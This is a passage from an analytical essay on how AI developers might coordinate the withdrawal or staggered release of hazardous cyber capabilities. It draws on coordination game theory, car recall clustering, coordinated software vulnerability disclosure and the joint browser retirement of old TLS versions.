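Some waiting remains sensible even then. Suppose the firms think an alarm is as likely to be true as false, and a 5-day test will show which it is. A real hazard does 1 unit of harm a day, and withdrawing over a false alarm does 20. Waiting for the result does 2.5 units of harm on average and withdrawing now does 10, so all the firms would choose to wait.

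People wait for information in laboratory experiments. In *An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing*, Hyndman and Çelen gave pairs of subjects three stages to choose between a safe action with a fixed payoff and a risky, irreversible one. Subjects who waited could see what their partner had done in earlier stages, and many delayed. Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2012) found substantial departures from equilibrium in a similar game. Some looked like noise, but others were systematic and arose because subjects missed subtle aspects of the game.

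Letting people choose when to act can still leave them better off. Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman (2014), in *The effect of endogenous timing on coordination under asymmetric information*, studied two players who may invest in an economy whose condition neither knows for certain. In theory, a sufficiently confident player invests at once, which can persuade a partner who would otherwise have done nothing to invest too. The early move reveals what the first player knows and removes the partner's doubt about what the first player will do. According to an earlier version of the study (Brindisi and Hyndman, 2011), the information influenced subjects more than the reassurance did, and being able to choose when to act significantly improved their welfare.

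If developers respond in the same way, a first exit would work mainly by convincing rivals that the hazard is real. An exit without stated reasons would be much less convincing, since rivals might attribute it to weak sales.

### When a hundred messages are not enough

Even if every firm is sure of the hazard, each may wonder whether the others know that it knows. Computer scientists study this as the *coordinated attack problem*. Two generals camped on opposite sides of an enemy can win only by attacking together. They communicate by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. The first general sends word to attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second confirms it but doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived. However many confirmations they exchange, the general who sent the last one doesn't know whether it arrived.

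*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) showed that people can't attain common knowledge when messages may fail to arrive. Morris and Shin (1996) wrote in a survey that common knowledge is necessary for perfect coordination. That leaves open how bad the outcome is when coordination is slightly less than perfect.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein turned the problem into the *electronic mail game* in 1989. One player learns whether conditions are right for a risky joint action. If they are, her computer sends a message, the other player's computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer sent. If each message has a 1% chance of being lost, about 100 are sent on average. Yet in Rubinstein's equilibrium the players never take the risky action, however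 many messages get through.

An example with two AI firms shows why. Firm A finds a hazard, and its computer sends firm B a warning. If both firms withdraw the capability, each gains 2. If both keep it, each gets 0. A firm that withdraws alone loses 3, while its rival loses nothing.

Suppose A has sent the warning and received no confirmation. Either the warning was lost, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost. The first is slightly more likely, because the second requires the warning to have arrived. A therefore puts the chance that B has the warning at only 49.7%. Even if B would leave on receiving it, A expects to lose 0.51 by leaving, so it stays. If B has sent a confirmation and heard nothing more, it is slightly more likely than not that A never received the confirmation and is staying, so B stays too. The same reasoning applies at every later message.

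The result changes if the firms have identical payoffs, so that both lose 3 when only one exits. The table gives A's expected payoff when A has had no confirmation and B will exit if it received the warning.

| Who loses 3 from a lone exit | A leaves | A stays |
|---|---|---|
| Only the firm that left | −0.51 | 0 |
| Both firms | −0.51 | −1.49 |

When both firms bear the loss, staying is no longer safe for A, because B may already have left, so A does better to leave. Once B has the warning, it can rely on A leaving. The plan fails only if the first message is lost, which happens 1% of the time. "Nobody leaves" remains an equilibrium, but the firms now also have a good one, as McLennan's result implies.

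A lack of common knowledge therefore does the most harm when the firm that moves first bears the loss alone. Firms in this position can agree on the best outcome and still disagree about who should take the risk. Adding more firms wouldn't solve the problem, since *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) finds effects like Rubinstein's in a version of his game with a very large population.

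### Does everyone have to know at the same moment?

Companies can't always act as soon as they learn something. Morris (2013), in *Coordination, Timing and Common Knowledge*, calls an event "effectively known" if a player knew of it when he last could change what he was doing. If a firm's safety committee meets on Mondays and a warning arrives on a Tuesday, the firm knows of the hazard that day but doesn't effectively know of it until the following Monday. Morris argues that the results of coordination games with such delays depend on players lacking effective common knowledge of the time.

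Under the usual definition, common knowledge has to reach everybody at exactly the same moment. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, point out that almost nothing meets this requirement. For example, nothing new that people say in a video meeting becomes common knowledge among them, because internet speeds vary slightly. Strictly, even a warning given to two firms in the same room would not become common knowledge.

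Gonczarowski and Moses propose a definition of common knowledge that doesn't require both parties to know at the same moment. When the sender sends a message, she knows that when the receiver gets it, he will know that when she sent it, she knew, and so on without end. Sending and receiving can be hours apart, as long as neither can happen without the other.

In their example, one of two generals learns around noon whether conditions will be right for an attack at sundown. She sends the other an emissary who is certain to arrive one to two hours later. Each general must start preparing at least an hour before sundown, and neither has an accurate clock. Under the old definition, they don't attain common knowledge before sundown, which is too late to prepare. Yet they have a simple equilibrium in which the first general prepares when she sends the emissary and the second prepares when the emissary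 arrives.

This deals with uncertainty about when a message arrives, but not about whether it arrives. Gonczarowski and Moses say that the electronic mail game is a different problem, because common knowledge is missing there under any sensible definition. The sundown also gives both generals a moment to aim for, so they lose nothing by preparing at different times. In Morris's 1995 note, by contrast, a player loses payoff for every moment of working alone.

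AI developers could copy the generals by sending a warning through a channel that is certain to deliver within, say, two days, and setting an exit date a week later. Each developer would have to trust the channel and the date, but wouldn't need to know exactly when the others read the warning. They would all face the hazard until the exit date.

Firms may not need a shared date if they can leave on different days. Dasgupta and colleagues compare two versions of a project that succeeds only if both players invest. The players can't see each other, but each gets increasingly accurate private information about the project's prospects. If they must invest in the same round, they can fail to coordinate even when their information is almost perfect. If each can invest in any round, they almost certainly succeed when there are enough rounds, and the delay disappears as their information becomes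 precise. A joint withdrawal is closer to the second version, since the hazard ends whenever the last firm leaves. But the players in that version lose nothing extra during the time between the first investment and the second, so the result is less reassuring when *k* is large.

### The canteen game

In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) used a game about office workers to test whether people hold back when common knowledge is missing. Of the 802 participants, 680 played for money through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 122 were students who played in class without pay.

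Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, the best outcome is to meet in the canteen for coffee. Going to their separate offices is slightly worse. It is much worse if one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, or if either goes to the canteen at 9:00 or later.

Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't tell whether the colleague's arrival time is 8:40 or 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, but has to consider that the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and face the same doubt. Each earlier arrival time adds another layer of knowledge, but none makes it common knowledge that there is time for coffee.

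Both players get the same payoff from every combination of choices, apart from an adjustment for how certain each said they were. Bolander and colleagues proved that the best joint plan is always either for both to go to the office every time or for each to go to the canteen whenever they arrive before 9:00. The canteen plan fails only when one arrives at 8:50 and the other at 9:00, which accounts for 2 of the 12 possible pairs of arrival times. By a simple count of those pairs, it would be the better plan if the loss from a failed meeting were less than four times the value of the coffee. For players who declared the highest certainty, the loss was about 900 times that value, so always going to the office was far better, even though the best outcome for both was to meet in the canteen.

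Few players followed either plan. About 90% of those who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. Pairs who both arrived before 8:50 met there more than 80% of the time, but when one player arrived at 8:50, almost half the pairs ended up in different places.

Mistakes cost online players most of their $10 starting bonus, part of which they lost in every round. Always going to the office would have left each player $9.80 after ten rounds, but players kept $2.36 on average. Only 46 of the 340 pairs completed all ten rounds with money left. Experience helped little, as online players chose the canteen slightly less often after a failed meeting, but failures then occurred at earlier arrival times.

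Afterwards, fewer than 4% of players recognised that no arrival time made the canteen completely safe. When asked about arriving at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both had come before 9:00. They may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense, but their confident play at early times suggests they also saw no danger.

*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas et al., 2014) reports that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that allows them to coordinate. The two studies are compatible, because people may respond strongly to common knowledge and also believe they have it after one or two layers of "she knows that I know".

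If executives reason like these players, a lack of common knowledge would seldom stop them from acting. More likely, one firm would withdraw, confident that its rivals had understood the same warning, while a rival that heard it late would not. But the canteen players chose alone and had at most a few dollars at stake. A company with lawyers and a board may be far more cautious about withdrawing first.

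### Doubt whether the others share the interest

A firm that gains nothing by staying may still suspect that its rival gains. In the example with *h* = 1, *k* = 4 and *R* = 50, suppose a rival with the same interests would follow after 2 days, while one with a private gain would never follow. A firm that leaves first loses 10 if the rival follows and 250 over the 50 days if the rival doesn't. If it does nothing, it loses 50. The firm should therefore leave first only if it thinks the chance that its rival shares its interests is above 83%.

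A firm needs much less confidence to withdraw a model if it can restore it later, especially if it can do so quickly. If it would restore the model after 10 days without a response, it loses 90 from a failed attempt, and the chance of success it needs falls to 50%. If it would restore the model after 3 days, it loses 62 and needs a 23% chance. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, firms needed less trust than this even though they could not restart, because continuing to race was so destructive.

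This doubt can make two firms wait for a long time even though neither gains privately from waiting. A firm can't prove that it has no private gain just by saying so, as with the promises made at Davos. A better signal is an action that only a firm that shares the common interest would take, and under some conditions that action is waiting.

### When waiting helps

*Coordination via delay* (Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger, 2023) starts from a game in which two players each choose between a safe action and a risky one. If both take the risky action, each gets 4, but a player who takes it alone gets nothing. The safe action gives the same amount, between 2 and 4, whatever the other player does. If that amount is 3, a player needs to be at least 75% sure that the other will take the risky action before taking it too.

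They then add a first round in which players can either commit irreversibly to the safe action or wait without penalty. Everyone learns whether anyone took the safe action, and those who waited make a final choice. Because a player who wanted the safe action could have taken it immediately, waiting suggests that a player intends to take the risky action if everyone else waits too.

The argument also requires players to be unwilling to hurt others when they gain nothing by it, since someone who waited and then played safe would mislead the rest for no benefit. More than 90% of the subjects tested for this had such preferences. The main experiment used groups of four, some with fixed members and some reshuffled at random. Groups rarely reached the best outcome when all four members had to choose at once. Both kinds of group reached it significantly more often when members could wait, and the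 great majority of subjects planned to wait and then follow what the others had done. The usual equilibrium analysis would also have allowed everyone to wait and then play safe, so the result supports the idea that subjects took waiting as a signal.

The signal depends on which action a player can't undo. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer that could publish today but holds back tells its rivals something about its intentions, provided that it loses little by waiting. Alibaba could have sent such a signal by withholding the weights of its latest model. Continuing to sell a hazardous capability sends no such signal, because a firm that never intends to withdraw it would also keep selling. A seller can show its intentions only by withdrawing the capability where its rivals can see.

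### When the answer is yes

The table applies the two examples to firms that already know the hazard is real. The third and fourth rows are for two firms.

| Situation | Does strategic delay persist? |
|---|---|
| No private gain, and a lone exit does no harm | No. Each firm leaves when it learns of the hazard |
| No private gain, a lone exit is harmful, and exits are hidden | It can. Leaving together and never leaving are both equilibria |
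| No private gain, a lone exit is harmful, and the rival sees it and follows in less than *hR*/(*h* + *k*) days | No. The first firm to learn leaves first |
| The same, but the rival takes longer | Yes, until something else ends the hazard |
| A private gain above *h*/*N*, and exits are hidden | Yes, with no limit |

A profitable cyber model probably belongs in the last row if its owners can hide whether they still use it internally. When a product is on sale, other firms can see whether it has been withdrawn, and a private gain brings back the war of attrition. The faulty test networks of summer 2026 come closer to the first row, because no one profited from them and a firm could repair its own without hurting the others. If firms were slow to fix such a flaw, it would more likely be because they had not noticed it or did not want to admit it.

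## How long have joint withdrawals taken in other industries?

Car makers, software companies and browser makers have all had to remove hazards they shared, and the dates are better documented than in AI. The four cases in the table took between three months and more than four years. Only the last case is a withdrawal as defined earlier, because car makers and software companies normally repair a defect and keep the product in use.

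| Case | Firms | Planned time | Actual time | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takata airbags | 4 car makers, April 2013 | No common plan | About 4 years 5 months after Honda's first recall | The extent of the defect emerged slowly |
| DNS flaw, 2008 | Dozens of software vendors | 99 days from their first meeting | 99 days, but 122 for Apple | Preparing repairs in secret |
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18 | Makers of chips, operating systems and cloud services | 222 days from the first report | 216 days | Difficult repairs, cut short by a leak |
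| TLS 1.0 and 1.1, from October 2018 | 4 browser makers | 17 to 20 months | About 21 months for most major browsers, 47 for Internet Explorer | Notice to websites, then the pandemic |

### Car recalls

Car companies often announce recalls within days of each other. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Hiding in the Herd*, examined 3,117 American recalls between 1966 and 2013 to see whether one company's recall triggers others. In their statistical model, each company has a normal recall rate, which depends on things like the number and age of its car models, and a competitor's recall raises that rate for a while. A cluster is a leading recall and the later recalls it seems to have triggered.

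By this definition, 73% of recalls occurred in clusters. On average, a cluster formed after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 following recalls. The Kelley School of Business at Indiana University, where Ball works, reports 266 clusters. If they didn't overlap, they covered about half of the 48 years, so there was a recall roughly every 4 days inside clusters, and recalls were still common outside them, at roughly one every 10 days.

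The stock market gives companies a reason not to go first. The penalty for leading a recall was as much as 67% larger than for following one, although the sums were modest. After adjustment for the size of the recall and other factors, followers' shares did 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points better than leaders' in the first week, or about $40 million for a company worth $30 billion, the average in the study. After about a month, the difference was no longer detectable.

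Mukherjee and colleagues also built a game in which two firms each know of a defect and face a daily cost that grows the longer they leave the product on the market. Once one firm announces a recall, the other should follow immediately, because the benefit of following fades. Before that, a firm weighs the cost of one more day against the chance that its rival will go first. Suppose the penalty is 100 for the first firm and 60 for the second, and the rival has a 5% chance of going first on any day. Waiting a day then saves 2 on average (5% of 40), so the firm waits as long as the daily cost is below 2. This is the same comparison as in the war of attrition, where the prize for leaving second was *v*.

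The example keeps the penalties constant. In the real data, the first firm's penalty grew with the time since the last cluster ended, which makes a long wait less attractive.

#### Hiding or learning?

Ball thinks firms delay recalls, consciously or not, until they can hide them among other firms' recalls. Clusters could also form because firms learn from a rival's recall, check their own cars and find the same fault. If so, the later recalls should often involve the same component as the first, but only 81 of the 266 clusters (30%) contained even one that did.

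Only 32% of the clusters that began with a brake recall included another brake recall, which is fewer than chance alone would produce. Brakes accounted for 14% of all recalls, and these clusters had 8.6 followers on average. If the followers had been a random sample of recalls, about three in four of these clusters would have included another brake recall. Clusters vary in size, which lowers the expected figure, though probably not to a third. Learning about a shared defect therefore can't explain most of the clustering. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) gives an example of recalls that were only loosely related. Ford recalled cars for leaky fuel tank valves on 21 August 2017, and within days Honda announced a fuel tank recall and Chrysler an oil hose recall.

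Explanations other than hiding remain possible. Abbring and Yu (2026), in *Interdependent Hitting Times*, point out that people or firms may stop something together because one exit makes others want to leave, because the same shock hits them all, or because they were alike to begin with. A fatal crash in the news or a stricter regulator might lead several car makers to announce recalls they had been preparing anyway. The recall study adjusts for differences between firms and between quarters of the year, but these adjustments could miss a shock that lasts only a few weeks.

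Toyota's record also has more than one possible explanation. According to the Kelley School of Business, 31% of Toyota's recalls started a cluster, compared with 5% to 9% for other firms. A recall by a company known for quality may give competitors especially good cover for their own recalls. It may also convince them that the regulator has raised its standards.

Going first can have benefits as well as costs. In *Recall Campaign Timing*, Kumar, Steven and Guntuka (2025) studied American recalls from 2010 to 2015 and found that acting after competitors was advantageous, but with diminishing returns. They also found that starting first had advantages for sales.

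Even if firms do wait to hide their recalls among others, that wait probably accounts for only a small part of the delay. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022), in *The Recall Decision Exposed*, collected the official chronologies of 2,120 recalls by 27 manufacturers between 2009 and 2018. On average, manufacturers issued a recall 282 days after first becoming aware of the defect. In the older data, a new cluster began about every 66 days, so a firm that was ready to recall would often have had a cluster to hide in at once, and usually within about two months, which is less than a quarter of the 282-day average.

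The size of the recall seems to matter more. Recalls of fewer than 100 vehicles took 125 days on average, and those of more than half a million took 571. Bigger recalls cost more, which gives a firm a reason to stall, but they may also take longer to investigate. The manufacturers reported when they became aware of each defect. To check those dates, Astvansh and colleagues searched 1.6 million customer complaints and found an earlier one about the same defect for only 21 of the recalls. The result is reassuring, but a company's engineers could have known about a defect before any customer complained to the regulator.

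#### A defect from one supplier

Most recall clusters involve unrelated defects, so we can learn little from them about how long firms take to remove a hazard they share. The airbags made by the Japanese company Takata are a better comparison. Their inflators could explode and throw metal fragments at the driver. Honda first recalled some 4,000 cars for this in November 2008. On 11 April 2013, Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Mazda together recalled about 3.4 million. All four had used airbags that Takata made in Mexico between 2000 and 2002 (Emerson, 2013, *Toyota Set to Be #1 in Recalls for Fourth Time*).

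The long gap between those dates seems to reflect the car makers' dependence on Takata rather than a standoff between them. They relied on Takata to say which inflators were bad, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to fraud for giving them false test data. A common supplier can warn a whole industry in one day, but it can also hide a defect from every company it supplies. Suppliers matter in ordinary recalls too, since Astvansh and colleagues found one mentioned in 47% of the chronologies.

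AI development also has few large firms and some common suppliers, such as the testing contractor Irregular. The disclosures that followed OpenAI's in July 2026 resemble a cluster of car recalls, but unlike most such clusters, they concerned the same kind of fault. Learning from OpenAI's disclosure better explains at least Anthropic's, since Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's news.

The comparison fails on repair, because a mechanic can replace an inflator and be confident that the danger is gone, while AI developers have no standard part to fit and no agreed test for identifying defective models. They also have no equivalent of the chronologies that American law requires from car makers, which is why the dates when they learned of a hazard are so often missing.

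### Security flaws with many owners

A researcher who finds a flaw in software usually follows *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. The researcher tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a patch, and they publish on an agreed date. The period of secrecy before that date is called an *embargo*. If several vendors' products have the same flaw, a neutral coordinator often brings the vendors together. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University.

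Under an embargo on a security flaw, vendors gain by acting too early, whereas the usual problem in a joint withdrawal is that companies gain by delaying. A vendor that publishes its patch early protects its own customers and takes the credit, but attackers can study the patch and use the flaw against everyone else's customers. The vendors therefore promise each other to wait for the slowest, so most of the delay is agreed rather than strategic.

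#### One day in July 2008

When someone types in a website's name, a server in the domain name system (DNS) asks other servers for the matching numerical address. In early 2008, these servers recognised a genuine reply mainly by a reference number with 65,536 possible values. The American researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way that year to get unlimited guesses at that number, by making a server look up one non-existent name after another. A single correct guess could redirect an entire domain, such as a bank's, to an attacker's machine.

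On 31 March, Kaminsky and 15 other experts met at Microsoft's headquarters. They agreed on a fix and a common release date, and on 8 July Microsoft, Cisco and many others, including the maker of the most widely used DNS server software, released patches together. The embargo had lasted 99 days from the meeting without a leak. Apple did not release its patch until 31 July.

The patch made each server send its questions from an unpredictable port, one of about 64,000 numbered channels, so an attacker had to guess the port as well as the reference number. This raised the number of combinations to as many as 4 billion, which made the flaw far harder to exploit but didn't remove it. The patch also didn't reveal Kaminsky's method, because random ports protect against many kinds of forged reply.

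Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained the flaw at a conference on 6 August. This second period of secrecy was meant to last 29 days but lasted 13. One researcher published a good guess on 21 July, a security company accidentally confirmed it the same day, and attack code was circulating within days. By then the main vendors had released their patches, but many server operators had not installed them.

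#### Meltdown and Spectre

Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work in advance. Meltdown and Spectre are flaws that let a malicious program use traces of this advance work to read protected data, such as another program's passwords. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's chips, while Spectre affected those of Intel, AMD and Arm. Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, reported the problem to the three companies on 1 June 2017, and several other teams discovered it independently.

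Project Zero normally published after 90 days, which would have been 30 August. It allowed more time, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. But the operating system Linux is developed in public, and outsiders noticed its programmers making large, hurried changes to how it separates programs from its own memory. In late December an AMD engineer wrote in a public message that AMD's chips did not need the change, and his explanation hinted at the flaw. The news site The Register reported the story on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days ahead of schedule.

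Many patches were ready, but some vendors had to rush, and others had not been notified. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't warned the US government's cyber emergency team before the news broke. On 22 January Intel asked customers to stop installing one of its updates because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

For the 2008 embargo, the vendors needed one fairly simple change, which did not reveal the attack. For the 2017 embargo, they had to combine changes to chips, operating systems and cloud services, and part of the work was public. A secret is also more likely to leak when more firms have to keep it for longer. If each of ten firms has a 0.1% chance per day of leaking it, the secret has a 37% chance of lasting through a 99-day embargo and a 12% chance of lasting through a 216-day one.

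Software vendors that share a flaw without an embargo follow each other much sooner. *The Attack of the Clones* tracked how 8.4 million computers received patches for 1,593 flaws in popular Windows programs. It included 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. The second program's patch came a median of 11 days after the first, and at most 118. During that time, attackers could use the first patch to find the flaw and exploit it in the second program.

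#### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

An embargo needs an end date, or the slowest vendor can hold up the rest indefinitely. The usual penalty for missing that date is public disclosure of the flaw. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to estimate how disclosure affects patching. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The researchers thought this might reflect CERT/CC's closer contacts with vendors and the value of its analysis.

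The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, questioned the popular belief that publicity helps. It plotted how long flaws remained unpatched in a data set from the same research, covering 2001 to 2003. Such a plot can mislead if the flaws that became public differed from the others, for example by being harder to repair. The 29-day figure may be too high or too low for the same reason, because nobody chose at random which flaws to disclose.

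*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that the time a vendor takes to patch a flaw depends on the other vendors that share it, both direct rivals and those in other markets, possibly because any of them might publish first and expose the rest.

Deadlines have since become routine. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, after 120. Project Zero gives vendors 90 days. If they release a patch in time, it withholds the technical details for another 30 days so that users can install the patch. For flaws attackers are already using, the deadline is 7 days. Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. There was no comparison group, so other improvements in the industry may explain some of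 the change.

In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but not what the flaw is. Companies that build on the product then know a patch is due and can prepare to pass it on. Everyone gets a common date at little risk, because attackers learn almost nothing they can use.

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is much like a flaw shared by several vendors, and AI developers are few enough to meet in one room, as Kaminsky's group did. They also run their main models on their own computers, so they can apply a repair without waiting for millions of users to install it. But a patch for ordinary software usually closes a particular hole, and testers can check that the attack no longer works, whereas a filter that blocks one jailbreak may let a reworded version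 through. The best AI developers can hope for may be a repair like the DNS one, which left the flaw in place but made it far harder to exploit. If the hazard is the capability itself, the companies would have no patch to prepare and would use the embargo to arrange a withdrawal.

### A common end date for old encryption

Browser makers have jointly withdrawn support for two versions of Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 date from 1999 and 2006 and permit outdated methods of encryption. On 15 October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) each announced that their browsers would stop supporting both versions in the first half of 2020.

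The four had a good reason to move together. If only one browser refuses to open an old website, its users are likely to blame the browser and switch to another. The site's owner has little need to upgrade until all the main browsers refuse. By 2018 the old versions made up only 0.5% of Chrome's encrypted connections, according to Google, so no browser maker had much to gain by keeping them. The long notice was mainly for website owners.

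Mozilla was the first to disable TLS 1.0 and 1.1, two old versions of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, in Firefox 74 on 10 March 2020. Within two weeks it had restored them, because some government websites with information about COVID-19 still depended on them. Google postponed its change in Chrome from March to July, and Microsoft announced a delay on 31 March. Mozilla disabled the old versions again on 30 June, and Google and Microsoft did the same in Chrome and the new Edge browser in mid-July. Microsoft did not disable them in Internet Explorer, which many companies kept for old internal systems, until September 2022. In 2021 Apple still described the two versions as deprecated on its devices and due for removal.

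The four companies had no obvious private motive for waiting. The pandemic hit them all in the same weeks and made blocking a website more harmful. Mozilla's retreat also shows the risk of going first, since for those days Firefox users could not reach pages that opened in other browsers. This could happen because the companies had agreed to act within a half-year rather than on a single day.

A model by Abbring and Yu helps explain why Internet Explorer withdrew so much later than the other browsers. Two large stores in a declining shopping mall attract customers for each other, so each will stay open in worse conditions alongside the other than it would alone. If that effect outweighs the differences between the stores, both close at the same moment; otherwise, one closes first and the other stays open until conditions get worse. Firefox, Chrome and Edge were similar enough to leave within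 about two weeks of one another. Internet Explorer had customers who still needed the old versions after the other browsers had left.

Like the browser market, AI has a few firms whose products outsiders can test. Anyone can check within seconds whether a browser accepts TLS 1.0, and customers would quickly notice if a developer had closed access to a model. It is much harder to check that a developer has removed a hazardous skill from a model that remains on sale, because the model may not show the skill in one test but still show it when someone words the request differently.

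Browser makers also had a replacement, TLS 1.2, which had been available since 2008 and which nearly every website supported before the four companies named a date. A developer that withdraws a cyber capability has nothing equivalent to offer the defenders who use it. The older TLS versions were also a mild enough hazard that the companies could give 17 months' notice and then delay about four months more. If attackers are already using a capability, that much notice would leave the danger in place for most of the time that matters.

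## When does withdrawing or disclosing early do harm?

Even a firm that cares only about reducing harm may do better to wait before withdrawing a model or disclosing a flaw. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 in June 2026, people who defend computer networks lost the model along with everyone else. Attackers can learn of a flaw from an early disclosure before anyone has repaired it. And if an alarm turns out to be false, people have put up with the disruption of a precaution they didn't need.

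Whether early disclosure does harm depends largely on whether attackers would soon find the flaw anyway. Suppose a repair takes 30 days, and attackers need 2 days to turn a public announcement into a working attack. Announcing the flaw immediately leaves users exposed for 28 days. If the firm keeps quiet and attackers have a 1% chance per day of discovering the attack themselves, users are exposed for about 4 days on average. At 10% a day, they are exposed for about 20 days. If an announcement led a third of users to switch the product off until the repair was ready, announcing would be better than secrecy at 10% a day but much worse at 1%.

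### A head start for defenders

AI raises that daily chance, because attackers can use the same models as defenders to look for the same flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies the earlier decision of when an AI developer should give each side a new model.

The game has three players: a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and can release the model to both sides immediately, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or withhold it from both for all 48 weeks of the game. The defender and attacker then race to fix or exploit one to three software flaws, each attempting one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker can find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from the patch once it has shipped. Better models make most of these steps more likely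 to succeed.

A patch protects only the users who install it. Landolt and colleagues assume that a ninth of users install it each week, because software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. Under that assumption, an attack three weeks after the patch ships still does two-thirds of its full damage.

The paper's estimates for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, imply the following average times for one flaw. The attacker's times don't account for learning about the flaw from its patch.

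| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working attack | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 50 days | 71 days |
| Only the defender | 82 days | 71 days |
| Neither side | 82 days | 92 days |

The patch comes first only if the defender alone has the new model. In the main example, which has two flaws, the laboratory does best to give the defender a 24-week head start. Compared with immediate public release, this reduces the defender's expected loss by about a quarter and the frequency of attacks by about a fifth.

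When attacker and defender both moved from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent, but the defender's loss fell slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2. Returning both sides to GPT-4o would therefore reduce attacks but leave the defender slightly worse off, presumably because patches would also come later. In this model of attack and defence, a withdrawal does more good if defenders can keep the capability.

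The success rates behind these results are estimates by GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues had the model play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from benchmark results and developers' own documents. To test how much the results depended on these estimates, they drew 150 sets of rates for each of four model upgrades, based on how much the estimates differed across the five roles. A head start for the defender was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. But the true uncertainty is probably larger, because one model can make the same mistake in all five roles.

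In the same estimates, the attacker is ready first only with the newer models. With GPT-4o on both sides, the defender ships a patch after 243 days on average and the attacker is ready after 275, although many users would not yet have installed the patch by then. The paper's explanation for the attacker finishing first is that the defender has more steps to complete, but the result also depends on how much better the "experts" thought the newer models had become at attacking.

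The figure of 168 days is even less certain. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks, half as long. It also varies with the cost of delay to the laboratory, for which there are no public data. Landolt and colleagues say that the model supports a strategy, not a precise duration.

### Mythos Preview as a test

Anthropic tried such a head start in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview so they could look for vulnerabilities before the public had the model. Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

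That is good evidence that early access helps a capable defender. It doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented, since nobody knows which of the 271 flaws attackers would have found. Mozilla is also a favourable case because Firefox can install updates automatically, while a hospital or power company may need months to patch its systems. Organisations outside the programme had no early access, but they benefited if they used software that a partner had repaired.

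In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company. If the wait ended in June, the partners had exclusive access to the model for about two months, well short of the 168 days in the paper.

Defenders' head start over attackers may have been shorter still. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in cyber skill in the same month, so an attacker who could get past its safeguards had no need to wait for Mythos. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work, but it matters here because when several developers have the same capability, one of them can't give defenders a head start unless the others hold back too.

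### The encryption scare of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published four encryption papers based on work by unreleased Claude models. One described a new way for a future quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to resist quantum attacks.

The attack is far from practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, a 302-digit number, even against the weakest versions of the standards. The group added that older attacks need vastly less computation and are also impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that the findings do not break this kind of encryption.

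Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before it told the public. The published accounts don't give the date when Claude found the attack, so the full delay is unknown. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation said that Anthropic had first planned to publish on 25 November and postponed twice, according to *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (Basis Desk, 2026), an AI-written summary of his remarks. He blamed the leaks that followed on having too many reviewers, who were using ordinary office tools such as Slack.

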